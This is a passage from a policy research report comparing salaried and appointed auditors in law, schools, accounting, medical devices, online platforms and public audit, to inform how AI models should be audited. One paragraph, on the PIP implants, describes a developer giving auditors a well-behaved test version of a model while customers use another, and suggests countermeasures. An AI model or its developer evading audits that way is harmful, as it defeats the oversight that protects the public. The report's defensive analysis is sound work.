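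This evidence comes from 20 interviews, 13 of them with lawyers who had taken appointments, so it can't show how often lawyers held back, but it does show how a public appointing body could weaken an audit without any corruption. Suppose an AI regulator has ten models waiting for release and can choose between a team that usually finishes in six weeks and one that often asks for another month because it has found something odd. Officials under pressure to clear the backlog may keep appointing the first team, and the second will learn to ask for less time. In the earlier model of an auditor's incentives, reporting a flaw would then lower the chance of future work even though the developer had no say in the appointment. Appointment by rota or lottery would prevent this, as long as officials couldn't quietly drop difficult teams from the list.

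Anderson and Heaton say they can't separate the effect of employing lawyers rather than appointing them from the effects of pay, teamwork and other differences. Their study compares two complete systems. It would support replacing Philadelphia's appointments with a bigger defender's office, but it can't show whether a well-paid, randomly appointed team with its own investigators would do worse than salaried staff.

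### Permanent and contract inspectors in English schools

Ofsted, the public body that inspects schools in England, uses both permanent and contract inspectors. Their work is closer to auditing than a defence lawyer's is, because they judge an organisation against a standard and publish a grade. Christian Bokhove, John Jerrim and Sam Sims found that permanent inspectors gave harsher grades on average than contract inspectors.

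That fits the idea that a salary makes it easier to deliver bad news, but there are other explanations. If an inspectorate sends its permanent staff to the schools it is most worried about, they will give lower grades even if they judge exactly as contract inspectors would. Researchers can adjust for a school's previous grade and its pupils' results, but not for a warning that only the inspectorate has seen. Contract inspectors who also work in schools might go easy on colleagues, or they might have a more realistic idea of what a school can achieve.

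A harsher inspector isn't necessarily more accurate either. Imagine 100 schools, of which 30 have serious weaknesses. The permanent inspectors fail 40 schools, of which 28 are weak and 12 are good. They miss two weak schools, so they make 14 mistakes in total. The contract inspectors fail 25 schools, of which 24 are weak and one is good. They miss six weak schools, so they make seven mistakes. The permanent inspectors catch four more weak schools but wrongly fail 11 more good ones, so they do less harm overall only if missing a weak school does more than 2.75 times as much harm as failing a good one.

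If a model might help somebody make a biological weapon, most people would accept far more false alarms than that to avoid a miss. But a developer that gets too many may stop taking the findings seriously, and its engineers will spend time fixing things that weren't broken. We can't tell from the grades alone which inspectors are better. In Gujarat, back-checks showed that the harsher reports were also more truthful, and a comparison of AI auditors would need back-checks too.

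### How far this applies to AI audits

Defender offices can be severely overloaded. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Utah's defenders were assigned as many as 525 minor criminal cases each and that some in Louisiana had 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours per client. A court held New Mexico's chief defender in contempt after his overstretched office failed to appear in five cases. The homicide unit in Philadelphia had some protection from this because its contract entitled it to one murder case in five, so its results come from an office with a limited caseload.

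The appointed lawyers in Philadelphia had no such limit. Newspapers reported in the early 1990s that one had represented 62 murder defendants in two years. So appointing people case by case doesn't prevent overload when few people want the work, and AI currently has few qualified auditors. In the three federal districts that Iyengar studied closely, though, heavier caseloads were associated with more convictions for defenders' clients but not for appointed lawyers' clients. The caseload measure was rough because it left out the appointed lawyers' private clients.

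In the earlier example of a standing office with a queue, more requests made developers wait longer, but each audit stayed equally thorough. Courts set hearing dates, so an overloaded defender often can't make clients wait and does less for each one instead. An AI audit office facing a fixed release date would be under the same pressure, and its average time from request to report might look excellent while its staff ran fewer tests. A government could guard against this by copying Philadelphia's limit and sending audits above it to appointed firms.

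Defence lawyers also differ from auditors in that a good defender is on the client's side. Interviewees in Philadelphia said defenders did well partly because they visited clients often and won their trust. The same closeness would raise the risk of capture for an auditor. In DeAngelo's terms, the studies of defenders are evidence about the effort and skill that go into finding things. They provide almost no evidence on whether a salaried auditor would report a finding that the client wants to hide, because a defence lawyer's duty is often to keep the client's secrets.

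Researchers can count verdicts and compare sentences, although a shorter sentence isn't always a more just one. A model audit has no verdict to count, and if nothing goes wrong after release, the auditor may have been right or lucky. Audits are also so much rarer that, at the earlier estimate of about 20 a year for six developers, collecting as many cases as Anderson and Heaton had would take more than 150 years.

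A regulator could compare the two designs faster by adapting the comparison of San Francisco's co-defendants. It would give a standing office and appointed auditors the same version of the same model, rather than sending some models to each, and keep the two teams from seeing each other's work. With ten secretly planted flaws in each of ten test models, each team would have 100 chances to find and report one. That is still a small test, since the flaws in one model may have a lot in common. It would also double the demands on the developer's staff, and it couldn't measure capture, which might take years to develop.

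## Auditors hired and paid by the companies they audit

Capture may take years to develop, so it's easiest to study in a profession whose members often stay with one client for decades, such as the accountants who audit listed companies. Many of these companies publish what they pay their auditors, some governments have forced companies to change auditors, and serious errors often come to light later, when a company has to correct its old accounts. The records also give some idea of what a new auditor costs, which was only assumed in the earlier break-even example.

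### How a listed company gets its auditor

In the United States, a committee of the company's directors chooses the auditor and sets the fee. In the EU, the board proposes a firm, shareholders vote on it, and the company pays, as de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld explain in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (2020). The Illinois law on AI audits works in much the same way.

An audit engagement with a listed company can be as short as a year, but companies usually renew it. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the US Congress's audit office, found that the largest American companies had kept the same audit firm for about 22 years on average. The EU now limits an audit firm to ten years by default, followed by a four-year break. Member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites new bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit. The United States requires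 the partner in charge to rotate but lets the firm stay indefinitely.

These auditors are therefore appointed, but their jobs can last longer than many government careers. They are useful for this comparison because researchers can study the same kind of auditor in the first year with a client and in the tenth.

### What the first year costs

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, compared the hours and fees of Italian auditors at different stages of an engagement. In the first year, new auditors worked 17% more hours than normal but charged 16% less. If both figures applied to the same audit, the firm would earn about 28% less per hour (0.84 / 1.17 = 0.72).

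In the following years, the firms charged above-normal fees that more than made up for the first discount. Fees in the final year were 7% above normal. This pattern suggests lowballing, where a firm bids low to win a client and recovers the loss once leaving would be troublesome for the client.

Some Dutch companies also got discounts when they changed auditors. Many companies switched early because they expected a national rotation rule, and 74 of the 114 listed companies that de Jong and colleagues studied switched at least once between 2012 and 2016. First-year fees fell by an average of 9.4% among companies in the main Amsterdam share index but rose by 16.3% at other companies. Audit firms seem to have accepted lower fees to win famous clients. One survey respondent reported first-year fees that were often 50% below cost. De Jong and colleagues worry that firms will respond to such discounts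 by spending fewer hours on first-year audits, which need more, although the Italian auditors worked longer despite earning less.

The 17% covers only the auditor's own hours. GAO also tried to include the firms' marketing and the companies' costs of choosing a new auditor and helping it settle in, and estimated a first-year increase of between 43% and 128% of a normal year's fee. This estimate was illustrative and based on predictions by firms and companies, nearly all of which thought rotation would cost more than it was worth.

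In the invented example of a standing office, a newly appointed auditor cost $1.6 million per audit, 60% more than the $1.0 million for a returning one. That difference is within the GAO range but far above the Italian figure. If a new auditor cost only 17% more, a returning one would cost about $1.37 million, so rehiring the same firm would save much less than the example assumed, and the office would break even at about 12 audits a year instead of 20.

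AI audits probably have higher start-up costs than financial audits. An accountant arrives at a new client already knowing the standards that every listed company follows, but frontier developers have no common way of recording training runs or testing safeguards.

### New auditors and old errors

Despite the extra hours, Cameran and colleagues found that the quality of audited earnings in Italy was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. Researchers have to infer earnings quality from patterns in the accounts rather than by counting mistakes. But Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation* reports that a separate study, at Bocconi University in Milan, found that the Italian stock market regulator was more likely to caution audit firms in their first year with a company than in any other year.

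The Dutch evidence is weaker than it sounds. De Jong and colleagues base their finding of "a higher probability of errors" in first-year audits on a survey in which 57% of respondents thought the risk of deficiencies was higher in the first year and 18% disagreed. They also checked annual reports for seven possible signs of a strict or independent auditor, such as a qualified opinion or a delayed report, and found that none was clearly more or less common in the first year.

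American companies are more likely to correct serious accounting errors soon after changing auditors, which at first seems to show that new auditors are dangerous. *Data Points* (2025), a staff analysis by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), reports that from 2005 to 2024 about 3% of companies a year had to withdraw and reissue accounts because of a serious error. Just under 30% of these corrections followed a change of auditor within the previous year, although only 11% of companies change auditors in a typical year. That implies a yearly correction rate of roughly 8% for companies that had just changed auditors (0.30 × 3 / 0.11) and 2.4% for the rest (0.70 × 3 / 0.89).

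However, a correction concerns accounts that the company has already published, often with the previous auditor's approval, so the new auditor may have found the error rather than caused it. Companies with messy books may also be more likely to change auditors. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 helps rule out this second explanation, because all its clients had to leave, whatever the state of their books. Errors at its former clients were discovered faster than at comparable companies that kept their auditors.

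A new auditor may be worse at tasks that require knowing the company but better at noticing what the last auditor had learned to accept. This would explain why studies of rotation disagree. Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, built a model of the audit market in which longer relationships make audits cheaper and better. It predicts more errors under compulsory rotation, partly because audit firms invest less in clients they expect to lose. By contrast, Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied the risks that European auditors choose to highlight in their reports and found evidence in favour of changing the audit firm.

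Changing the audit partner but keeping the same firm seems to do little. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found that audit quality in the United States did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and found little benefit when a new partner from the same firm took over.

Italian companies appointed auditors for three-year terms and could renew them twice. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta used this rule to test whether auditors are more lenient with a client who can reappoint them. The accounts that auditors accepted were less optimistic in the third term, when no further renewal was possible. The study of Italian towns' auditors had a similar result. But a company auditor also knows the client better in its third term than in its first, so it is hard to separate the effect of that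 knowledge from the effect of ruling out renewal.

Audits may also weaken near the end of an engagement. About 59% of the larger American audit firms told GAO that, under compulsory rotation, they would probably move their most experienced staff to other clients as the end approached. Dutch companies were less likely to announce a profit warning or write down an asset in an auditor's last year, which might mean that departing auditors pressed them less.

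If an AI developer or regulator appoints a new auditor for every model, every audit is a first-year audit. An Italian audit firm that stayed for nine years needed 17% more hours for its first audit, which averages to less than 2% per audit over the nine, and only three of the nine fell in the period of lower quality. With a new auditor for each model, every audit would need the extra 17% and fall in that period.

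The length of the weak period in AI depends on whether auditors learn from time or from repeated audits. A financial auditor audits a company's annual accounts once a year. At the release rate Gomez and colleagues give, a team that stayed with one AI developer would begin its fourth model audit within a year of its first. If auditors learn from repetition, a two-year appointment would provide most of the benefit. But the developer's systems may change so much between models that some of what the team learned is out of date.

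### Inspecting the auditors

American accounting firms once reviewed each other's work. They could pick their reviewers, and tended to avoid those who had criticised them before. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, which is in effect a standing office that audits appointed auditors. Its inspectors choose which audits to review. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years.

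The PCAOB's main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest figures, which the board published on 13 August 2026.

| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Deficient, 2025 | Deficient, 2024 | Deficient, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
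| Deloitte | 64 | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| EY | 64 | 5% | 28% | 37% |
| PwC | 64 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| KPMG | 64 | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| BDO | 29 | 34% | 60% | 86% |

The rate for the four largest firms combined fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Smaller firms do much worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that in 2024 inspectors found problems in 39% of all audits they examined, and in about half of those at eight mid-sized firms. This fits DeAngelo's expectation that large firms do better work. AI audits may have the same problem, because many AI auditors are small specialist organisations.

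These percentages are not error rates for all audits, because inspectors don't choose most audits at random. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that they pick most audits for risk and then examine only the parts most likely to contain problems. At Deloitte, they chose 48 of the 64 audits for risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four to examine particular topics. All of Deloitte's deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 were among those chosen for risk, so none of the 24 chosen at random over those two years had a serious deficiency. Twenty-four audits are too few to prove that ordinary Deloitte audits are sound. If 10% of them were seriously deficient, a random sample of 24 would still include no deficient audits about one time in twelve.

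A deficiency that inspectors find in an audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The inspectors see the auditor's files but not the company's own books, so they often can't tell. For example, they can say that the auditor tested too few sales records, but the sales figure may still be right. They also look at only part of each audit, so they can miss problems elsewhere.

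The sudden improvement in 2025 may not be entirely real. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8%. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in staff and technology. The post's author suspects softer inspection, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. This might mean that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings, though the author admits that this is speculation. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposed "auditor of auditors" for AI, outsiders would also find it hard to tell better audits from more lenient inspections.

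Research on earlier years suggests that inspection improves audits. American law requires the PCAOB to inspect foreign audit firms whose clients sell shares in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in those countries with auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls and warned that a client might not survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups showed no visible difference before inspections began, which makes it less likely that countries that admitted inspectors simply had better auditors.

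A warning that a client may fail isn't always a sign of a good audit. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, found that inspectors were more likely to find deficiencies in audits with such warnings, perhaps because some auditors use the warning to protect themselves. The evidence on weaknesses in internal controls is better. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors criticised more audits of internal controls, auditors failed more clients' controls, the controls they failed were in fact weak, and audit fees rose.

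Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that foreign audit firms' work improved after their first inspection by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. It improved even for clients that weren't listed in the United States.

In all of these studies, companies kept choosing and paying their auditors, so outside inspection can improve audits without removing that conflict of interest. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on financial auditing to argue for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors under government oversight. The inspection studies support that oversight, but they don't show that the developer should choose the auditor.

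### The PIP breast implants

Manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices in the EU need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private firm that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the firm. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that for years filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared.

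TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later admitted that he had told staff to hide the truth from the certifier. Inspectors from the French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants and a tip-off. By then hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

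Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, and had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law to decide when a negligent certifier owes patients damages.

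Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In 2020 the same court held that certifiers can in principle be liable to patients, and sent another woman's case back to a lower court. French courts disagreed for years, until a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too. Patients waited more than a decade to learn whether the auditor was liable to them, and the answer differed by country.

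The EU's newer rules for medical devices, which have applied since May 2021, address what TÜV Rheinland hadn't done. Certifiers must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matches the amount in the finished products. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier.

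PIP had the same certifier for more than ten years, so a longer engagement wouldn't have exposed it. The fee may have made TÜV Rheinland less curious, but the court cases can't show that, and a salaried official who followed the same rules and announced every visit could also have missed the fraud. An AI developer could similarly give auditors a well-behaved test version while customers use another. Auditors could guard against this by testing the public version without notice. They could also compare the developer's computing bills with its declared training runs, just as an inspector could have compared PIP's invoices with its implants.

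### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The closest existing technology audits are those required by Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content. The company chooses the auditor, but can't use the same one for more than ten years in a row or make the fee depend on the result.

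Companies published the first full round of reports in late 2024. Most of the auditors were large accounting or consulting firms. EY audited Google's services and Meta's Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a smaller firm that specialises in AI. The Act bars an auditor that has sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months. It doesn't bar the company's financial auditor. EY also audits the accounts of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, so a harsh report could put a much longer relationship at risk.

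Even so, several reports contained negative conclusions about particular duties. A company that receives one has a month to adopt a plan that says what it will fix or why it won't follow the auditor's recommendations, and it has to publish the plan. The audits have produced public lists of faults and promised repairs, but nobody has shown that this has made users safer.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, before the Act became law, that platforms could capture the auditors they paid. The Act also uses words such as "reasonable" and "effective" without setting a measurable standard, so auditors often relied on the platform's own definitions in their reports. An auditor can then confirm that a company follows its own process for reducing a risk without finding out whether the risk fell.

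In the auditors' defence, they had few precedents and no agreed benchmarks. The European Commission has adopted detailed rules on audit methods. It isn't bound by an auditor's approval, and it can investigate a platform itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide yearly turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Act. But a standing regulator can limit the damage from a lenient audit only if it has the staff to do its own checks.

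The Act already charges the same platforms a yearly fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, to fund the Commission's supervision. The Commission could use a similar fee to hire the auditors, but under the Act the platforms hire and pay their own.

### What a longer engagement would fix

A longer engagement saves start-up work, whoever pays for the audit. An auditor chosen by a regulator's lottery would need the same extra hours in the first year as one chosen by the company.

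Auditors lowball, or offer a discount to win a client, when the client chooses the auditor and they hope to be rehired. A firm that audits one model for a fixed fee, with no prospect of a second job, has no later fees from which to recover the discount. Appointing auditors for longer without changing who chooses them could make lowballing worse, because the winner would expect more years of fees.

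An auditor's leniency depends less on the length of the engagement than on whether the client can withhold the next contract. Italian auditors became stricter in their final term, when they couldn't be reappointed, and auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose or paid them. But independent pay doesn't stop an auditor from getting used to last year's mistakes, and the American nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to new plants after a few years even though the government pays them.

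## Public audit offices compared with private audit firms

In some countries the government appoints the auditors of public bodies, and gives part of the work to salaried staff and part to private firms. The audited body can't dismiss either kind of auditor, so the main complaint against the auditors of listed companies doesn't apply. This should make it easier to see what difference the employer makes, but comparison is difficult because the two groups rarely get the same work.

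### Scotland's salaried team and six firms

In Scotland, the Auditor General and the Accounts Commission choose an auditor for each public body and change the auditor every five years. Salaried staff at the national audit agency do about two-thirds of the yearly financial audits and six firms do the rest, according to Audit Scotland's 2025/26 report, *Quality of public audit in Scotland*. Auditors need permission to sell other services to the bodies they audit. These sales came to £25,000 in the latest round, or 0.09% of total fees, so the firms had little consulting income to protect.

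The salaried staff finished 64% of their audits for 2024/25 by the target date, compared with 40% for the firms. But the firms were catching up faster after the pandemic delays. Another 17% of the firms' audits were late but came less than 11 months after the previous year's, compared with 2% of the salaried staff's. Counting these audits as well brings the totals to 57% for the firms and 66% for the salaried staff.

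These percentages are not adjusted for the kind of public body audited, and some kinds are much harder to audit on time. Across both groups, auditors met the target for 91% of health service audits but only 45% of local government audits. At those rates, a team that split its work evenly between the two sectors would finish 68% of its audits on time, while a team with four local government audits for every health service audit would finish 54%, even though both teams performed equally well within each sector.

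The percentages also depend on which audits a team does first. Of the 94 audits that were late and not catching up, 37 were late mainly because of the auditor, and in 28 of those the auditor had put other audits first. The salaried team and one of the firms, Grant Thornton, deliberately prioritised larger audits, such as those of councils. That may well have been sensible, but the figures count a large council the same as a small board. If a government judged an AI audit office by the share of reports it finished on time, the office would have a reason to audit the simplest models first, even if that delayed the audit of the most dangerous one.

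The firms did better on quality, but the evidence is very thin. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reviewed eight of the financial audits, six by salaried staff and two by firms. Two of the six needed more than limited improvements, while neither of the firms' audits did. Even if a third of all the firms' audits had similar weaknesses, two picked at random would both be free of them 44% of the time. Among the previous year's audits, one by salaried staff and one by Deloitte received the lowest grade.

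Audit Scotland employs salaried auditors and also monitors the quality of all auditors' work, including theirs. It keeps the monitoring team separate from the auditors and pays ICAEW for an external assessment. An AI regulator with its own auditors would need a similar arrangement, especially if it also decided which firms to reappoint.

### How New Zealand shares out its audits

New Zealand's Auditor-General is by law the auditor of all of the country's public bodies, about 3,340, and can't turn any of them down. Its in-house practice, Audit New Zealand, does about half of the work outside schools, measured by fees (Courtney, 2024, *Report of the independent reviewer*), and private firms do the rest.

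The Auditor-General used to put most audits out to tender, but since 2003 has mostly allocated them directly. The criteria include an auditor's independence, skills and cost, and whether the country will keep enough auditors who know the public sector. Appointments usually last three years and can be renewed. On any audit of 150 hours or more, the senior people normally have to leave after six years, though a colleague from the same firm can replace them.

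The auditor proposes a fee, with a breakdown of staff and rates, and the Auditor-General's office checks it before the public body sees it. If the Auditor-General and the public body can't agree on a reasonable fee, the dispute goes to arbitration, which hasn't happened since 2009.

This is close to the pool of approved auditors that Stein and colleagues suggested for AI, and it avoids the delay of a tender for every job. Courtney, a barrister whom the Auditor-General engaged to check the process, prefers allocation to tendering in most cases. But she examined whether the decisions were fair and consistent, not whether the audits became better or cheaper.

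Public bodies pay for their audits whoever does them, and the Office of the Auditor-General requires Audit New Zealand to support itself from these fees. A standing office therefore doesn't have to depend on a yearly government grant. But its managers, like a firm's, then have to worry about months without enough paid work.

The Office of the Auditor-General's *Report on the quality of annual audits* says reviewers judged that 84% of the audit files they checked in 2023/24 met expectations, up from 74% the year before. The percentages combine in-house and private auditors, so they don't show which group did better. The reviewers concluded that even the auditors whose files fell short had reached the right opinion on the accounts.

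New Zealand's standing audit office had too much to do, so between 2021 and 2023 the Auditor-General moved about 80,000 hours of work from Audit New Zealand to other auditors, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Strengthening our core assurance role*. At 1,600 hours a year, that is 50 years of work for one auditor. Without private firms to do them, those audits would have had to wait or would have displaced others.

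But the firms couldn't take all the work because of a worldwide shortage of auditors. Interest.co.nz reports that many audits were deferred in 2022/23, including those of several councils, and that public bodies' satisfaction with the service fell from 71% to 69%. An AI audit office that relied on firms to handle its overflow could have the same problem whenever developers released models close together.

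### Private accountants and American defence contracts

Many American military contracts reimburse a company for the cost of its work. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which has about 3,500 salaried auditors, checks the costs that companies claim before the government closes the contract. In 2011 the agency had a backlog of about 21,000 of these audits. Some of the claims dated from 1996, according to GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025). In 2017 Congress required the Defense Department to use private accountants to help clear the backlog and to finish each audit within a year.

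The agency had largely cleared the backlog before the first accountants started work in 2019. Its officials told GAO that this was mostly because it had begun to audit fewer claims. It sorted them by risk and audited only 0.5% to 10% of the low-risk claims below about $100 million. An AI regulator could similarly skip minor updates to a model. But the defence agency had decades of records on which companies overcharged, and nobody has comparable records for judging which changes to an AI model are harmless.

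The private accountants did 485 of the 2,408 audits completed between the 2020 and 2023 budget years. The table gives GAO's averages for the period, except for the punctuality figures, which are totals.

| | Agency's own auditors | Private accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Audits per year | 481 | 121 |
| Estimated cost per audit | $384,731 | $45,257 |
| On time, where the one-year rule applied | 1,426 of 1,427 | 470 of 470 |
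| Savings for each dollar spent | $2.38 | $0.35 |

On these figures, private accountants cost 88% less than the agency, but GAO warns against comparing the two groups. The agency kept the riskier and more complex audits, including those of major companies where it has permanent on-site staff. Its costs also cover work the accountants don't do, such as screening each claim and deciding which ones to audit.

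The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non-Federal Auditors* (2025) includes figures that show roughly how much the size of an audit affects its cost. From 2019 to 2023, the average private audit covered $63 million in claimed costs, while the average agency audit covered $294 million. Dividing the cost of an audit by the amount it covered gives about $0.72 per $1,000 for private audits and $1.31 for agency audits. The agency's audits cost 8.5 times as much each, but only 1.8 times as much per dollar examined. Complexity and the extra duties could easily explain the rest of the gap.

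The savings have the same problem. A company the agency classified as low-risk probably has fewer false charges to find, so even an excellent auditor would save the government less by auditing it.

The DoD Inspector General also reviewed 16 private audits and found that 11 broke government auditing standards. In eight, the accountants didn't have enough evidence for their conclusions. But the inspectors had deliberately picked audits in which the accountants examined large sums and questioned little, so bad audits are probably more common in this sample than among private audits in general. The agency rejected the findings. It conceded that some of the paperwork could have been better but thought the evidence was sufficient.

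Agency officials had checked the accountants' work before accepting it, using lists of at least 91 requirements. In the 57 audits that GAO examined, the lowest score they gave was 96%. Six of those audits were also in the inspectors' sample. The officials' lists covered such things as arithmetic, grammar and the labels on documents, which helps explain why their scores differed from the inspectors' results. The DoD Inspector General recommended adding questions about whether the work met auditing standards. A regulator that appoints AI auditors could make the same mistake if it checks that a report has a section on every required risk but doesn't rerun any of the tests.

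Salaried staff at the same agency also did poor work. GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2009) found widespread quality problems in their audits, and a senator told a later hearing that every audit GAO had reviewed failed to meet the standards, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. GAO blamed the problems partly on managers who put output first. The agency was then doing about 30,000 audits a year, but by the 2025 budget year it issued only 2,480 audit reports, according to Reynolds, in *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*. Salaried auditors don't gain from shortcuts as contractors do, but they may still take them if their managers judge them by the number of reports they produce.

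Having both kinds of auditor helped when one private firm couldn't produce adequate plans for most of its audits. The government ended the order, and the agency's own auditors finished the work on time. An AI regulator with no auditors of its own would have to find another firm, perhaps only weeks before a release.

In 2021 the agency considered giving the accountants 25 to 80 more audits a year. It decided against this, partly so that its regional offices would keep their knowledge of local contractors. An office that outsources all its simple audits may also have trouble training new staff, who can't begin with the hardest ones. The agency sent Congress an evaluation of the programme in March 2026. According to GAO, the agency plans to keep using private accountants and to reassess the arrangement every year.

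All these accountants worked for the government, which chose and paid them. A law passed a year before the one on the backlog allowed a contractor to submit findings from a commercial auditor and required the agency to accept them without further audits. POGO objected in *Letting Contractors Pick Their Own Auditors is a Bad Idea* that such auditors might hide overcharging to win repeat business. The same objection applies to the Illinois law on AI audits, but not to private auditors in general.

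### England closes its audit office

England once had a mixed system much like Scotland's. From 1983 a public body called the Audit Commission appointed the auditors of local councils. Its own staff did about 70% of the audits, and private firms did the rest. In 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the Commission. Ministers considered it expensive and too inclined to tell councils how to run themselves. The Commission's audit staff moved to private firms in 2012, and the Commission closed in 2015.

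The law let councils in England choose their own auditors from the 2018/19 accounts onward, but about 98% let a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) choose for them. PSAA belongs to an association of councils and also sets the fees. England is therefore mainly a case of firms replacing salaried auditors, while the choice of auditor remained partly independent of each council.

The 2012 contracts cut fees by up to 40%, and auditors continued to meet deadlines for several years. The table shows the share of local audits in England that met the deadline.

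| Accounts for | Deadline | Audits finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 30 September 2016 | 97% |
| 2016/17 | 30 September 2017 | 95% |
| 2017/18 | 31 July 2018 | 87% |
| 2018/19 | 31 July 2019 | 57% |
| 2019/20 | 30 November 2020 | 45% |
| 2020/21 | 30 September 2021 | 9% |
| 2021/22 | 30 November 2022 | 12% |
| 2022/23 | 30 September 2023 | 1% |

By September 2023 more than 900 audits were overdue. About four years after the firms took over nearly all the work, 97% of audits were still on time, so outsourcing didn't cause an immediate collapse in timeliness. The pandemic can't have started the decline, because the share of audits finished on time had already fallen sharply in 2018/19.

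Several other things changed between the good years and the bad ones. The government brought the deadline forward by two months for the 2017/18 accounts. New contracts then cut fees by another 23% from 2018/19. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, the accounting regulator pressed auditors to do more work, and in councils much of that work went into property and pension valuations. Some councils had also borrowed heavily to buy commercial property, while cutting the finance staff who prepared the accounts.

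Late audits delay the audits of later years. In Scotland, auditors missed the due date for 35 of their 2025/26 audit plans, and in 22 of those cases the previous year's audit had been late or was still unfinished. A temporary shock like the pandemic can therefore make audits late long after it has passed.

Outsourcing may still have contributed, but with a delay. The firms took over experienced staff from the Commission in 2012, so they began with the Commission's knowledge. As those people retired or moved to better-paid company audits, the firms had little reason to train replacements for low-fee work. By 2020 fewer than 100 people in England were qualified to sign off a local audit. That shortage could have come from the outsourcing, the fee cuts or both, since the government used outsourcing to cut fees.

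Firms also left the market. Five firms held PSAA contracts from 2018, and Grant Thornton and EY had about 70% of the work between them. KPMG, which had won a large share in 2012, was no longer one of the five. Six firms, including KPMG, took part in the contracts that began with the 2023/24 accounts, and PSAA warned councils to expect total fees to rise by about 150%. Much of the original saving was probably never sustainable.

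Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government in 2020, blamed low fees and the early deadline. He also thought the system lacked a single body in charge. After the Commission closed, different organisations appointed the auditors, wrote their rules and checked their work, and none of them had the power to fix the backlog alone. If this explanation is right, the damage came from ending the Commission's coordinating role, which the government could have kept even if firms had done every audit.

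Scotland's record gives this explanation some support. Scottish councils follow the same accounting code and went through the same pandemic, and some of their auditors come from the same firms. Scottish audits were often late too, but by 2026 only one audit from 2022/23 and two from 2023/24 were still unfinished. If private firms alone could cause a collapse, the Scottish audits done by firms should have collapsed as well. But Scotland kept both its salaried team and its coordinating agency, so its better record can't show which of them helped. It also has far fewer councils.

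A better comparison is within England, between the bodies that lost their salaried auditors and the roughly 30% that firms already audited before 2012. If the loss of salaried staff caused the delays, late audits should have become more common in the first group than in the second. The fee cuts, the accounting rules and the pandemic affected both groups, but a researcher would have to allow for the reshuffling of contracts in 2018, which gave many councils a new firm.

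### Clearing the backlog without finishing the audits

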